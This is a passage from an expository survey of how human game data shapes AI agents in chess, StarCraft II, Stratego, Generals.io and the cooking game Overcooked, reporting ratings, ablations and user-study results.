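In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested the idea against people. Their program, Allie, learned from 91 million Lichess games to predict a player's next move, how long the player would spend on it and the result of the game. It searched longer in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. Over several weeks, versions of Allie and a Maia baseline played 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people.

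The table gives the rating at which each version of Allie performed against the weakest and strongest groups. The last column is the average gap between its performance rating and its opponents' ratings across all groups. A program that matched every opponent's strength would have a gap of zero.

| Version of Allie | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
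| No search, moves sampled | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| No search, always the top move | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Same amount of search every move | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| More search where people think longer | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Search adapted to human thinking time raised Allie's performance against the strongest group by almost 400 points over sampling alone. The share of human moves it matched rose slightly, from 55.7 to 55.9 percent. Always playing the most probable move helped much less and made Allie far too strong for beginners. The two versions with search used the same amount of computation on average, so the 210-point difference between them came from using it in the right positions. Players still complained of late-game blunders. Their comments that Allie felt human are weak evidence, because they knew they were facing a program.

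The Maia series has improved its predictions without search. Maia-2 replaced the separate models with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input and, as *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains, is meant to reproduce their mistakes too. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built Maia-3 on a new architecture. It matched 57.1 percent of moves on Allie's test set, compared with 52.0 percent for Maia-2 and 55.9 percent for Allie with search. Part of the improvement came from giving the network the previous seven positions. Similarly, the model in *Otter* (2026) matched 47.6 percent of moves from the current position alone and 55.2 percent when it also had the game's history and the clock. Such information helps predict human moves because people follow plans and hurry when they are short of time, though it is of little use to an engine looking for the best move.

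A model that predicts human moves more accurately does not necessarily play better. Search added only 0.2 points to Allie's prediction accuracy but hundreds to its rating, so Maia-3's higher accuracy does not imply that it is the stronger player. Monroe and colleagues argue that strength and human compatibility need not conflict, noting that the same architecture added more than 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained by self-play. But the two networks were trained on different games, so the result shows that one architecture can serve both goals, not whether a single agent can achieve both.

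*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that the usual measure, counting matched moves, misses the natural variety in how people play. Some researchers have therefore modeled individual players instead of rating groups. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts Maia-2 to a particular player from a small number of games by starting from models of similar players.

Reinforcement learning plays a smaller part in these programs than search does. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) applies it, with a KL penalty, to chess models that imitate particular players, but rewards moves only for being legal and correctly written. Because winning isn't rewarded, the results can't measure how much a human anchor reduces playing strength.

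*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on which players' moves search helps predict. The system keeps Maia-3 fixed, has a chess engine evaluate its 16 most probable moves, and trains a small network to adjust their probabilities to fit what people played. To isolate the engine's contribution, Carlson trained two versions on identical data, one with the engine's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced prediction error by 2.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1 percent for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6 percent for those above 3000. They helped most where Maia-3's most probable move failed tactically and the player had avoided it. Jacob and colleagues' search appears to correct the same kind of error.

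In Go, the same method gained nothing for amateurs and about 2 percent for professionals. The gain was similar for games from 2014–15 and from 2025, so professionals were finding these moves by calculation before they could have learned them from AlphaGo. The chess results are weaker evidence about players below 2800, because Carlson ran the engine on only a small share of the positions between 2500 and 2800. In that range, the full system improved on Maia-3 by under 1 percent.

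Carlson's data also posed a problem for building an anchor from the games of top-rated accounts, because a clone trained on the unfiltered games would have learned mostly from machines. Before filtering, engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied at least 76 percent of the positions from players rated above 3000.

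## AlphaStar: human replays as a guide to exploration in StarCraft II

DeepMind used human games at every stage of training AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games two years earlier, but AlphaStar needed them because an agent that started from random play learned almost nothing in the time the researchers gave it.

In a standard match, two players each control one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources to spend on more workers, buildings, fighting units and research. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to scout. Both play simultaneously in real time for about ten minutes, and a player who has no buildings left loses.

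### Why random exploration fails

At each step, AlphaStar chooses a type of action, the units to carry it out, a target and how long to wait before its next observation. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that these choices combine into about 10²⁶ possible actions, whereas a Go player never has more than 362. An agent takes thousands of actions in a match, but the game itself rewards only the result, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

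Learning from scratch is easier in Go than in StarCraft. Even random moves in Go eventually fill the board and produce a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first games. Two StarCraft players who act at random will seldom destroy each other's bases, and they can't learn from a draw which actions were good.

An agent that has learned to win can still get stuck on the strategies it already knows. Switching from ground units to aircraft, for example, takes a long sequence of correct actions, and random variation is very unlikely to produce the whole sequence. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019) concluded that a system without some prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

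### From replays to a league

The researchers first trained one policy for each race to imitate human play, using 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500 on MMR (the matchmaking scale of Blizzard, the game's publisher), the top 22 percent. They also summarized each replay in a statistic called z, which lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the match. The network received z as an extra input, except in a random tenth of cases, so it learned to play both with and without a prescribed strategy.

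They then fine-tuned the clone on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In matches between two Protoss players, this raised its win rate against Elite, a strong opponent built into the game, from 87 to 96 percent.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, every agent started as a copy of the fine-tuned clone, and a KL penalty discouraged it from diverging from that clone throughout training.

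The main agents, which would later play people, had a further incentive to use human strategies. At the start of a game, the researchers drew a z from the human replays and could reward the agent for following it. One reward depended on how closely the agent's build order matched the one in z, and others on whether it made the same kinds of units and buildings. Each type of reward was added to the reward for winning with a probability of 25 percent.

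The z rewards plausibly give the agent more practice at rare human strategies than the KL penalty does. Under the penalty alone, an agent can stay close to the clone by playing common strategies most of the time. A randomly drawn z sometimes calls for a rare strategy, which the agent then has to play for a whole game. When AlphaStar later faced people, the researchers supplied no z, so it chose its own strategy.

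The last use of human data was in the choice of opponents. To avoid the cycles that simple self-play can fall into, AlphaStar trained in a league, a growing collection of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. Main agents played against themselves and the rest of the league, with more games against opponents that were harder for them to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in either the current main agents (main exploiters) or the league as a whole (league exploiters).

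A main exploiter reset to the policy cloned from human replays once it beat the main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or after about a day if it did not. League exploiters had a one-in-four chance of resetting whenever they added a copy of themselves to the league. Each reset restored the cloned policy's full range of human strategies, so the exploiter could develop a different strategy. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

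### What each use of human data contributed

Vinyals and colleagues measured these contributions with an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see how much they matter. The Elo ratings below come from games against a fixed set of test agents. A bot that never acts is rated zero, and the ratings cannot be compared with MMR or with the Go ratings given earlier.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
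| Built-in Very Easy bot | 418 |
| Built-in Elite bot | 603 |
| Human clone, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data rated below the easiest opponent in the game. More surprisingly, reinforcement learning that started from the clone but had no penalty improved on the clone by only 84 points. With the penalty, the improvement over this period was 464 points, probably because the penalty kept the agent from forgetting human strategies before it had learned to use them well. Adding z brought another 140 points, though the ablation did not test z without the penalty.

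The ablation used a simplified setting with one map, only Protoss-versus-Protoss matches, and no exploiters. Reinforcement learning lasted 10¹⁰ steps, which a full-scale AlphaStar learner processed in a little over two days. The results show how fast agents learned from each starting point, but leave open how strong the agent without human data would have become after 44 days and whether the penalty would eventually have begun to limit the other agents.

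The test opponents may also have favored agents trained with human data. Some were early agents from the full league, which had started from the clone, and others had trained to follow particular human strategies. An agent with its own style of play could do worse against this group than against opponents in general. This bias could make the gaps between the stronger agents misleading, but it can hardly explain a rating so close to that of a bot that does nothing.

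### Ratings against human players

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service, against players who had opted into the experiment. The three clones averaged 3,699 MMR, above 84 percent of ranked players. After the full league training, the Protoss agent reached 6,275, the Terran agent 6,048 and the Zerg agent 5,835. These ratings put AlphaStar in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8 percent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

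The best professionals were still stronger. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who worked on the project, averaged 6,336 over 200 recent matches. A chart in DeepMind's earlier announcement, *AlphaStar* (January 2019), put Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players, at nearly 7,000. Under Blizzard's rating formula, a player rated 6,275 would win only about one game in ten against one rated 7,000.

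These comparisons are approximate because the final agents played only 30 games with each race. If their opponents were about equally strong, the standard error would be roughly 130 rating points. Playing anonymously also protected AlphaStar from opponents who might have studied its habits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings do not measure how easily a person could exploit the agent over repeated games.

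The clone was about 2,500 points weaker than the players whose wins the researchers used to fine-tune it. Reinforcement learning closed most of that gap, and AlphaStar finished near the lower end of that group. AlphaGo Master, by contrast, rose well above the best professionals after a similar start. The anchor could have kept AlphaStar near the human level, but so could the limits on its actions or the length of training. Its main agents improved steadily during the 44 days of training. The researchers did not publish a full-length run in which they loosened the anchor once exploration became easier.

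### The same method with less computing power

Two other groups soon built StarCraft II agents along the same lines with far fewer resources. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained StarCraft Commander (SCC) to play Terran against Terran on a single map. SCC also started from a clone, with a KL penalty for leaving it and rewards for following a z drawn from human games. Each agent they trained experienced about 30 years of game time, compared with 200 for each of AlphaStar's.

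SCC won five-game matches against four players ranked from Diamond to Grandmaster, though one Grandmaster took two games from it. In June 2020 it beat two champion professionals, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. Four games are too few to establish that it was the better player, and SCC read the game's data directly instead of moving a camera around the map. Still, the wins suggest that an agent can play at a professional level with a permanent human anchor.

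Wang and colleagues also tested how much human data the clone needed. Clones trained on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 replays all peaked at win rates a little over 70 percent against the Elite bot. The quality of the replays made more difference, and a clone trained on 17,173 replays from players rated above 5,300 reached about 85 percent. The full dataset became useful when the researchers processed more examples in each training update. After fine-tuning on 3,458 wins by highly rated players, the clone won more than 97 percent of its games. This test measures the clone's strength against a fairly weak bot, so it cannot show whether the small dataset contained enough different strategies to guide reinforcement learning.

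Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, had more trouble. Their agent played only Zerg against Zerg, and their system generated new game data at about one seventy-third of AlphaStar's rate. When they copied AlphaStar's league on this scale, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, the Zergling rush or the Roach push. It did so in several runs, despite having the human clone, the penalty and the z statistic. Human data evidently does not keep strategies in use if agents get too little practice to make them work.

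The group added more human knowledge to solve the problem. They fine-tuned six extra clones on games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and used them to initialize specialized exploiters. They also wrote rules for some critical situations, such as preparing defenses after seeing enemy aircraft, and penalized the main agent for ignoring these rules.

Han and colleagues also found that keeping the main agent close to a weak clone slowed its progress. The TStarBot-X clone sometimes lost to players in Platinum, one league below the Diamond league that AlphaStar's clone had reached. For the last 15 days of a 57-day run, they added a penalty, only in the first four minutes of each game, for departing from the agent's own policy from about 12 hours earlier. This anchor moved forward as the agent improved, and progress accelerated markedly.

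In a separate week-long comparison, adding the moving anchor also produced a stronger agent. But Han and colleagues' formula for the combined method still includes the penalty for diverging from the human clone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the agent would have gained from dropping that penalty. The finished agent beat two Master players 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. Neither Master normally played Zerg, and the agent, like SCC, did not have to use a camera.

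### Compatibility with an opponent

Compatibility with people means something different in StarCraft II than in Hanabi, because an opponent does not need to understand AlphaStar's intentions. It partly means robustness to the strategies people are likely to use. A perfect equilibrium policy would be robust without human data, but training only approximates one. If agents in the league stop using an attack that is popular among people, they can lose the ability to defend against it.

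To test for this, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 separate agents to follow chosen human strategies, such as an early attack with cannons or an early switch to flying units. The main agents never trained against these agents but did better against them as the league progressed. Similarly, SCC's exploiters struggled to discover the Reaper rush, a fast early attack common among human players, when they were rewarded only for winning. After the researchers rewarded them for following the strategy in human replays, the exploiters learned to execute it well, and the main agent learned to stop it, even against human players.

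Compatibility can also mean playing in a way that people recognize as fair. AlphaStar could select any group of units in a single action and target places outside the camera view more precisely than a person could. Vinyals and colleagues report that in practice it did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they credit the human prior, the habits it had learned from replays. Their evidence is the judgment of TLO, a co-author, that the agent's control was excellent but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve.

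Other evidence suggests that imitation is a weak safeguard. The version of AlphaStar that beat TLO and MaNa 5–0 each in December 2018 had also learned from human replays, but it had looser limits on its actions and did not use a camera. On average it acted less often than either player, which DeepMind attributed partly to imitation, but its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than theirs. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI* that before DeepMind restricted how fast the agent could act, its play was "a little bit degenerate", often relying on one favored unit and a single perfectly executed attack. Soon after the restriction, TLO saw more varied strategies.

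The final AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. In the ablation setting, relaxing the limit made the agent weaker, possibly because it spent its training perfecting unit control instead of exploring strategies. SCC had no such cap, and its average rate rose from 250 to about 400 actions a minute during reinforcement learning, despite the penalty for departing from human play. The higher rate is still comparable to that of top players, but the increase suggests that an anchor slows the drift toward mechanical advantages without stopping it.

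A penalty for departing from the clone cannot remove advantages over human players that the clone itself has. Han and colleagues note that a person must select units and then give them an order, whereas AlphaStar and TStarBot-X do both in one step. The clone uses the same interface, so it has this advantage from the start.

### New strategies

AlphaStar's play changed considerably as the league developed. In the early version, agents first favored risky surprise attacks with cannons or invisible units called Dark Templars. Later they built up their economies with more workers than usual, or sacrificed two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers. In the final version, the main agents' mix of units shifted gradually, while the exploiters quickly tried many combinations.

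Many of the exploiters' strategies worked only against particular opponents. Across the league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone. The human clone gave the exploiters a varied starting point, and the main agents trained against the strategies the exploiters found.

Professional players described AlphaStar's play in different ways. MaNa was surprised by "a very human style of gameplay" in the early version. TLO thought it used familiar strategies in unconventional ways. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional who had advised the project, said the final version had "strategies and a style that are entirely its own". All three descriptions may be accurate, since an agent can handle its units much as people do and still combine them in unusual ways. However, all the comments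 appeared in DeepMind's own announcements.

No published measurement shows how rare AlphaStar's strategies were in human games. The charts of unit production compare agents with earlier agents, and an agent could differ from earlier ones by switching from one well-known human strategy to another. Han and colleagues examined the replays of AlphaStar's Zerg agent against people and found that in matches against other Zerg players, it produced only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens, whereas human players also used many other units.

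SCC provides a clearer case of novelty. Against TIME, it built many Vikings, which can fight in the air or on the ground, and landed them to fight. Wang and colleagues report that people seldom used this strategy and that some players adopted it after the match. Adoption is better evidence of the strategy's value than praise, because players had a reason to copy it only if they expected it to work. The case also shows that a KL penalty does not rule out useful new strategies, perhaps because a player can reach an unusual strategy through fairly ordinary actions.

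### Strong agents without human demonstrations

In Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, OpenAI Five learned without imitating human games. By 2019 it had beaten professional players, even though Dota 2 shares StarCraft's long matches and hidden information. It still relied on human knowledge, because its designers gave it frequent handmade rewards for progress during a match, simplified some rules, limited the choice of characters and programmed parts of its behavior directly. It also used a great deal of computing power, which Han and colleagues put at 1,536 graphics processors and 172,800 processor cores. OpenAI Five shows that an agent can solve the exploration problem without human demonstrations, but not that it can do so without other human guidance.

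The board game Stratego is a purer test. Each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see, and games can last up to 2,000 moves. DeepMind (2022) trained DeepNash from scratch by self-play to the level of human experts. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, an agent that reached a far superhuman level for a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself and beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15 games to 1, with 4 draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). It needed about one thirty-fourth as many training games as DeepNash, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026).

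Long games and hidden information therefore do not make human data necessary. But Stratego gives players far fewer actions to choose from than StarCraft, because they move one piece at a time, and it has no economy to develop before the fighting can begin.

Generals.io, a simple real-time strategy game, is closer to StarCraft. Players expand across a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, build armies under fog of war and try to capture the enemy general. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent by plain self-play, with no human games, no league and no reward except for winning or losing. The agent finished first in ten consecutive weekly rankings and beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. One of them had 256 games in which to look for weaknesses, whereas AlphaStar was never tested against a single player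 over so many games.

Exploration was a problem here too. When the generals started at the normal distance of at least 17 steps, a random agent hardly ever captured the enemy general and so learned very little. Straka and colleagues first placed the generals 2 to 6 steps apart and widened the gap in five stages as the agent improved. Like the human replays in AlphaStar, the easier starting positions made early success likely enough for the agent to learn from it.

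The new agent also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier one that had started from a clone of expert play, losing only because of a connection failure. This does not show that the human data limited the earlier agent, because the new one also had a different network and a much faster simulator. The comparison with AlphaStar's ablation is also loose. According to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a walkthrough of the project, the new agent trained for 260 billion steps, 26 times as many as AlphaStar's ablation allowed, on a game with only a few thousand possible actions per turn.

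It is unclear whether easier starting positions would work in StarCraft II. Placing bases close together would let a random agent win more often, but mostly through early attacks, and those wins would do little to teach it to use aircraft or other late-game units. TStarBot-X got stuck on early attacks even with human data. A designer might need a series of practice scenarios for different units, and choosing them would again draw on human knowledge of the game.

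Recent research on StarCraft II has not settled the matter. A survey, *Learning to Play* (2026), still uses AlphaStar's combination of supervised learning and self-play among a population of agents as its example for the game. *Reflection of Episodes* (2025) also draws on expert experience, along with the agent's own, but focuses more on making the agent's decisions interpretable. Nobody appears to have published a full-length StarCraft II league that started from random play. DeepMind's claim that such a system would have almost no chance therefore rests mainly on the short ablation and on methods from 2019. Progress in Stratego since then is a reason to doubt that the claim still holds.

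## Overcooked: training against a learned model of a person

AlphaStar's designers used human games to shape how the agent played. In their version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, Carroll and colleagues used recorded human play only to train the agent's partner, a model that imitates human players, and did not anchor the agent itself to human play.

### The game and its five kitchens

In Overcooked, two players cook in a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. On every step, each player moves in one of four directions, stands still or interacts with whatever is in front of them, for example by picking up an onion. A test game lasts 400 steps.

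Both players see the whole kitchen, so unlike in Hanabi, they have no hidden information to share. The hard part is predicting what the other player will do and adapting to it. Each of the five kitchens makes this hard in a different way.

| Kitchen | Coordination problem | Human games used |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a tight space and easily collide | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some jobs than others | 17 |
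| Coordination Ring | The cooks must travel around a ring without blocking each other | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter saves carrying them around it | 15 |

### Building a partner from a few games

Pairs of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played the human games. Each game lasted about 1,200 steps. Carroll and colleagues discarded incomplete games and any that scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone. They randomly split the remaining games for each kitchen between the agent's training partner and the human proxy, so each of these two models learned from only six to nine games.

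Because the clones had so little data to learn from, the researchers gave them 64 hand-chosen features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, instead of the full state of the game. The clones also sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made a clone act at random once it had spent three steps in the same place. When paired with copies of themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but they scored much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

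The agent trained with PPO and treated the clone as part of its environment. When it started with a competent clone, it tended to learn little and let the clone earn the points. In four of the kitchens, the researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone. In Cramped Room, the replacement began after 500,000 steps and finished after 3 million. Forced Coordination didn't need this, because an idle agent there would earn nothing.

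The researchers compared this agent with five others. One learned by self-play. Another learned by population-based training, in which three agents trained with one another and an altered copy of the best periodically replaced the worst. A third worked out a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step and planned again after seeing what its partner did. A fourth also planned, but used the clone to predict its partner. The fifth was the clone itself, included to test pure imitation.

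### Scores with the human proxy

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with copies of themselves. They did much worse with the human proxy, and struggled even to match a pure imitation agent. The agent trained with the clone did better than both.

Part of the drop was unavoidable because the proxy played less efficiently than a self-play agent, which lowered the score of any team that included it. To measure the rest, the researchers trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy. This agent and the proxy scored less than two self-play agents, but far more than a self-play agent and the proxy. The self-play agent's low score with the proxy was therefore mostly due to a failure to work with this partner. The clone-trained agent closed part of the gap between the self-play agent and the gold standard, and the remainder reflects differences between the clone used in training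 and the proxy used in the test.

Results also varied with the kitchen and the agent's starting side. On one side of the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the clone-trained agent learned its job poorly and left most of the hard work to its partner. On the other side, a team of one agent and the proxy outscored a team of two agents, apparently because the proxy's role was hard to learn through reinforcement learning.

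The planners ran in only two kitchens because they needed so much computation. The joint planner outscored the self-play agent when each played with a copy of itself, but its score fell far below the gold standard when it played with the proxy. It seems to have lost much of its score because it expected the partner to move without delay. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did much better, but one that used the other clone as its model often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. The planner and the clones always took their most probable action in these tests, so nothing broke the loop. An approximate model of the partner was enough for reinforcement learning to improve on self-play, but not for a planner that relied on every prediction.

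These tests favored the clone-trained agent because its training partner and the proxy had the same design, used the same features and learned from the same group of players. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training partner probably resembled the proxy more than it resembled a real person.

### Scores with people

The researchers then recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk. In a between-subjects design, each person played all five kitchens with only one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both the self-play and population-trained agents in three kitchens, and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Across all kitchens, the type of agent had a statistically significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained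 agent (p < .01).

The result depends somewhat on which games count. The researchers removed 41 games, some because they were broken and others because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over population-based training remained significant, but the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The overall effect was also weaker, at F(2,250) = 4.10. The paper reports p < .01 for this effect, but the correct value is about .02. The removals were spread fairly evenly across the three agents, so they probably did not create the effect, but the evidence for an advantage over plain self-play is moderate.

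In some kitchens, a person paired with the clone-trained agent outscored pairs of people. Learning from human games did not limit the agent to human performance, as one would expect, since the method copies people only in the partner's role. The human scores come from the first 400 steps of longer games, so they may slightly understate how well people would do in a short game.

The advantage over self-play was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, even when a person stood in the way. Unlike the proxy, people could learn to keep clear. This adaptation helps self-play agents most, because people have to work around their habits. The clone is also a less accurate model of real people than of the proxy. The two sets of scores also come from different versions of the agents,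 because the researchers improved the training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations.

### What the agent learned from its partner

Carroll and colleagues describe some differences in behavior, though they present their interpretations as speculation. The Asymmetric Advantages layout has two pots. The self-play agents used only the top pot and would wait beside it for a person to collect the soup while the person was busy filling the other pot. The clone-trained agent used both pots, depending on the situation.

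In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually kept to one direction, clockwise or counterclockwise, in a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so they and the agent kept colliding until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent took the shorter path when carrying a dish to collect soup, even if a person was in the way, but tended to adjust to the person's route when carrying onions.

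The agent can learn these skills just by practicing with a partner who uses either pot or travels in either direction. Its dependence on the practice partner also explains why it did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor. It had trained for mistakes real people did not make and had little experience of what competent people would do instead.

*OvercookedV2* (2025) reports trials of the agents that Carroll's group had released, including the clone-trained one, in Cramped Room, the easiest kitchen. When a person did something unusual, such as leaving dishes on several counters, the agents stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly put down and picked up the same onion. The trials were informal, but they suggest that a clone fitted to a handful of games leaves many ordinary situations out of the agent's training.

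### Human behavior or more variety?

Carroll and colleagues raise another explanation for their results. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent trained with a clone meets a wider range of situations. This variety, rather than the clone's resemblance to a person, may have made the agent more robust.

"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" gives two reasons to doubt that unfamiliar situations explain the self-play agents' failure. Population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust, yet its agents also failed with the proxy. The planner also did badly, even though it can compute a plan from any situation. The planner is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on past experience, and it improved once it had an accurate model of its partner. The population result is weaker evidence because a population of three agents that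 keeps replacing its worst member with a copy of its best may have little variety, and a more diverse population might do better.

Even so, the researchers acknowledged that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They proposed training a single agent to work in any kitchen, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jha and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that self-play across many kitchens could produce agents that worked well with people.

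However, varying the surroundings did not remove private conventions. Zhang and colleagues tested the same approach in a simple game where two agents score only if they both go to the same one of two goals. With unfamiliar partners and goal locations, agents trained by self-play across many layouts scored only about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. All the partners in that test were programs, but the result suggests that agents learn different things from practicing in many situations and from practicing with many partners. Carroll's clone may have supplied some of both kinds of practice.

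A more direct test would replace the clone with a partner that acts just as randomly but has not learned from people. If the agent still coordinated well with humans, the variety in its partner's behavior would explain the result better than the human data. The comparisons in the 2019 study do not separate these two explanations as clearly.

### Better clones

The hand-chosen features helped the clones learn from a few games, but a designer would have to find new ones for each new task. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, tried to clone players from the full state of the game instead. They reasoned that people play much closer to optimally than to randomly, so a clone should not have to start from random weights. They trained an agent by self-play across a range of about 10 trillion possible kitchens and used its weights as the clone's starting point. The network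 had already learned to make soup, so it only had to learn from the human data how people fall short of good play. AlphaGo was trained in the reverse order, with self-play starting from a clone.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated human, a program with some settings fitted to human data. It played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens, and half of these games were used as training data. A clone that started from random weights completed no deliveries in the five test kitchens. The clone that started from self-play weights came much closer to the simulated human's score.

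The two clones nevertheless had almost the same prediction error. The simulated human stood still on about 55 percent of steps, as real players do, and the failed clone kept its error low mainly by predicting that the human would stand still. Next-action prediction error alone would not have shown that only one of the clones was a usable partner.

Whether human data helped also depended on the quality of the clone. An agent trained with the failed clone did worse with the simulated human than an agent trained by self-play alone. Agents trained with the better clones had the highest scores in almost every kitchen, though sometimes by small margins. Yang and colleagues conclude that without a good model of people, assuming they play optimally works fairly well in *Overcooked*. This may be partly because people in this game differ from self-play agents more in speed than in strategy, which would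 not hold in a game like Hanabi.

Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, tried to capture more of the variety in human play. A vision-language model generated descriptions of what each player might have been thinking from recorded games. The clone learned to act on both these descriptions and the situation, and a second network generated new descriptions, in encoded form, during play. With a human proxy in Cramped Room, the new clone averaged 151.8 points, compared with 115.8 for a clone of the same basic design without the descriptions. In Asymmetric Advantages, the scores were 227.6 and 215.8.

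The new clone was clearly a more capable partner for the proxy, but a higher score does not make it a more faithful imitation of people. Trivedi and colleagues hope such clones can stand in for humans when developers test other agents. A clone that cooks better than the people it copies could make those tests misleading.

An ordinary clone also does not learn during a game, so an agent that trains with it cannot discover that people do. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a method in which the agent learns the value of actions from recorded games instead of by playing. The data came from 20 games between people given various instructions. The agent then faced new tasks that rewarded it for changing its partner's behavior, such as getting a person to pick up tomatoes instead of onions.

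The agent learned a way of influencing its partner that the researchers confirmed was absent from the recordings. The recordings did contain parts of the behavior, such as a player picking up a plate by mistake and putting it down on a counter, and the agent combined these parts into a useful strategy. Although it learned only from human data, it could find a new strategy because the method rewarded results rather than resemblance to human play.

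### Modeling many different people

A single clone blends the habits of everyone in its data, but different people may want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to cook only tomato soup. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents as partners and uses no human data. An agent trained this way ignored the person's preference and added onions to their tomatoes, which made the soup worthless.

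*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMMA, a method for representing such differences. One network converts a recorded game into a short list of numbers that summarizes the player's style. Another uses those numbers and the game so far to predict what a player with that style would do next. The researchers create a new partner for each training game by drawing a new list of numbers at random, so the agent also trains with partners whose styles fall between those of the players in the data.

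The recordings can come from people, programs or both. In the combined version, the model first learned how to play from 100,000 games between simulated agents. The researchers then adjusted it with a few dozen human games and drew most of its partners from the region of styles where those human players fell.

Eighty people tested nine agents in random order, in one-minute games. They played in Counter Circuit and a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table gives average scores for six of the agents. Maximum Entropy Population is like Fictitious Co-Play but also encourages the simulated partners to behave differently from one another.

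| Agent | Source of its training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a single clone | Human games | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA | Human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Simulated agents | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | Simulated agents | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA | The same simulated agents | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| GAMMA, combined version | Simulated agents and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

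The single clone was a poor training partner in Counter Circuit, as it had been in 2019. In the harder kitchen, training with it produced a better agent than any method that trained directly with simulated agents. One of those methods, not shown in the table, produced an agent that never learned to use tomatoes. Human games are most useful when they contain strategies that simulated partners have not found.

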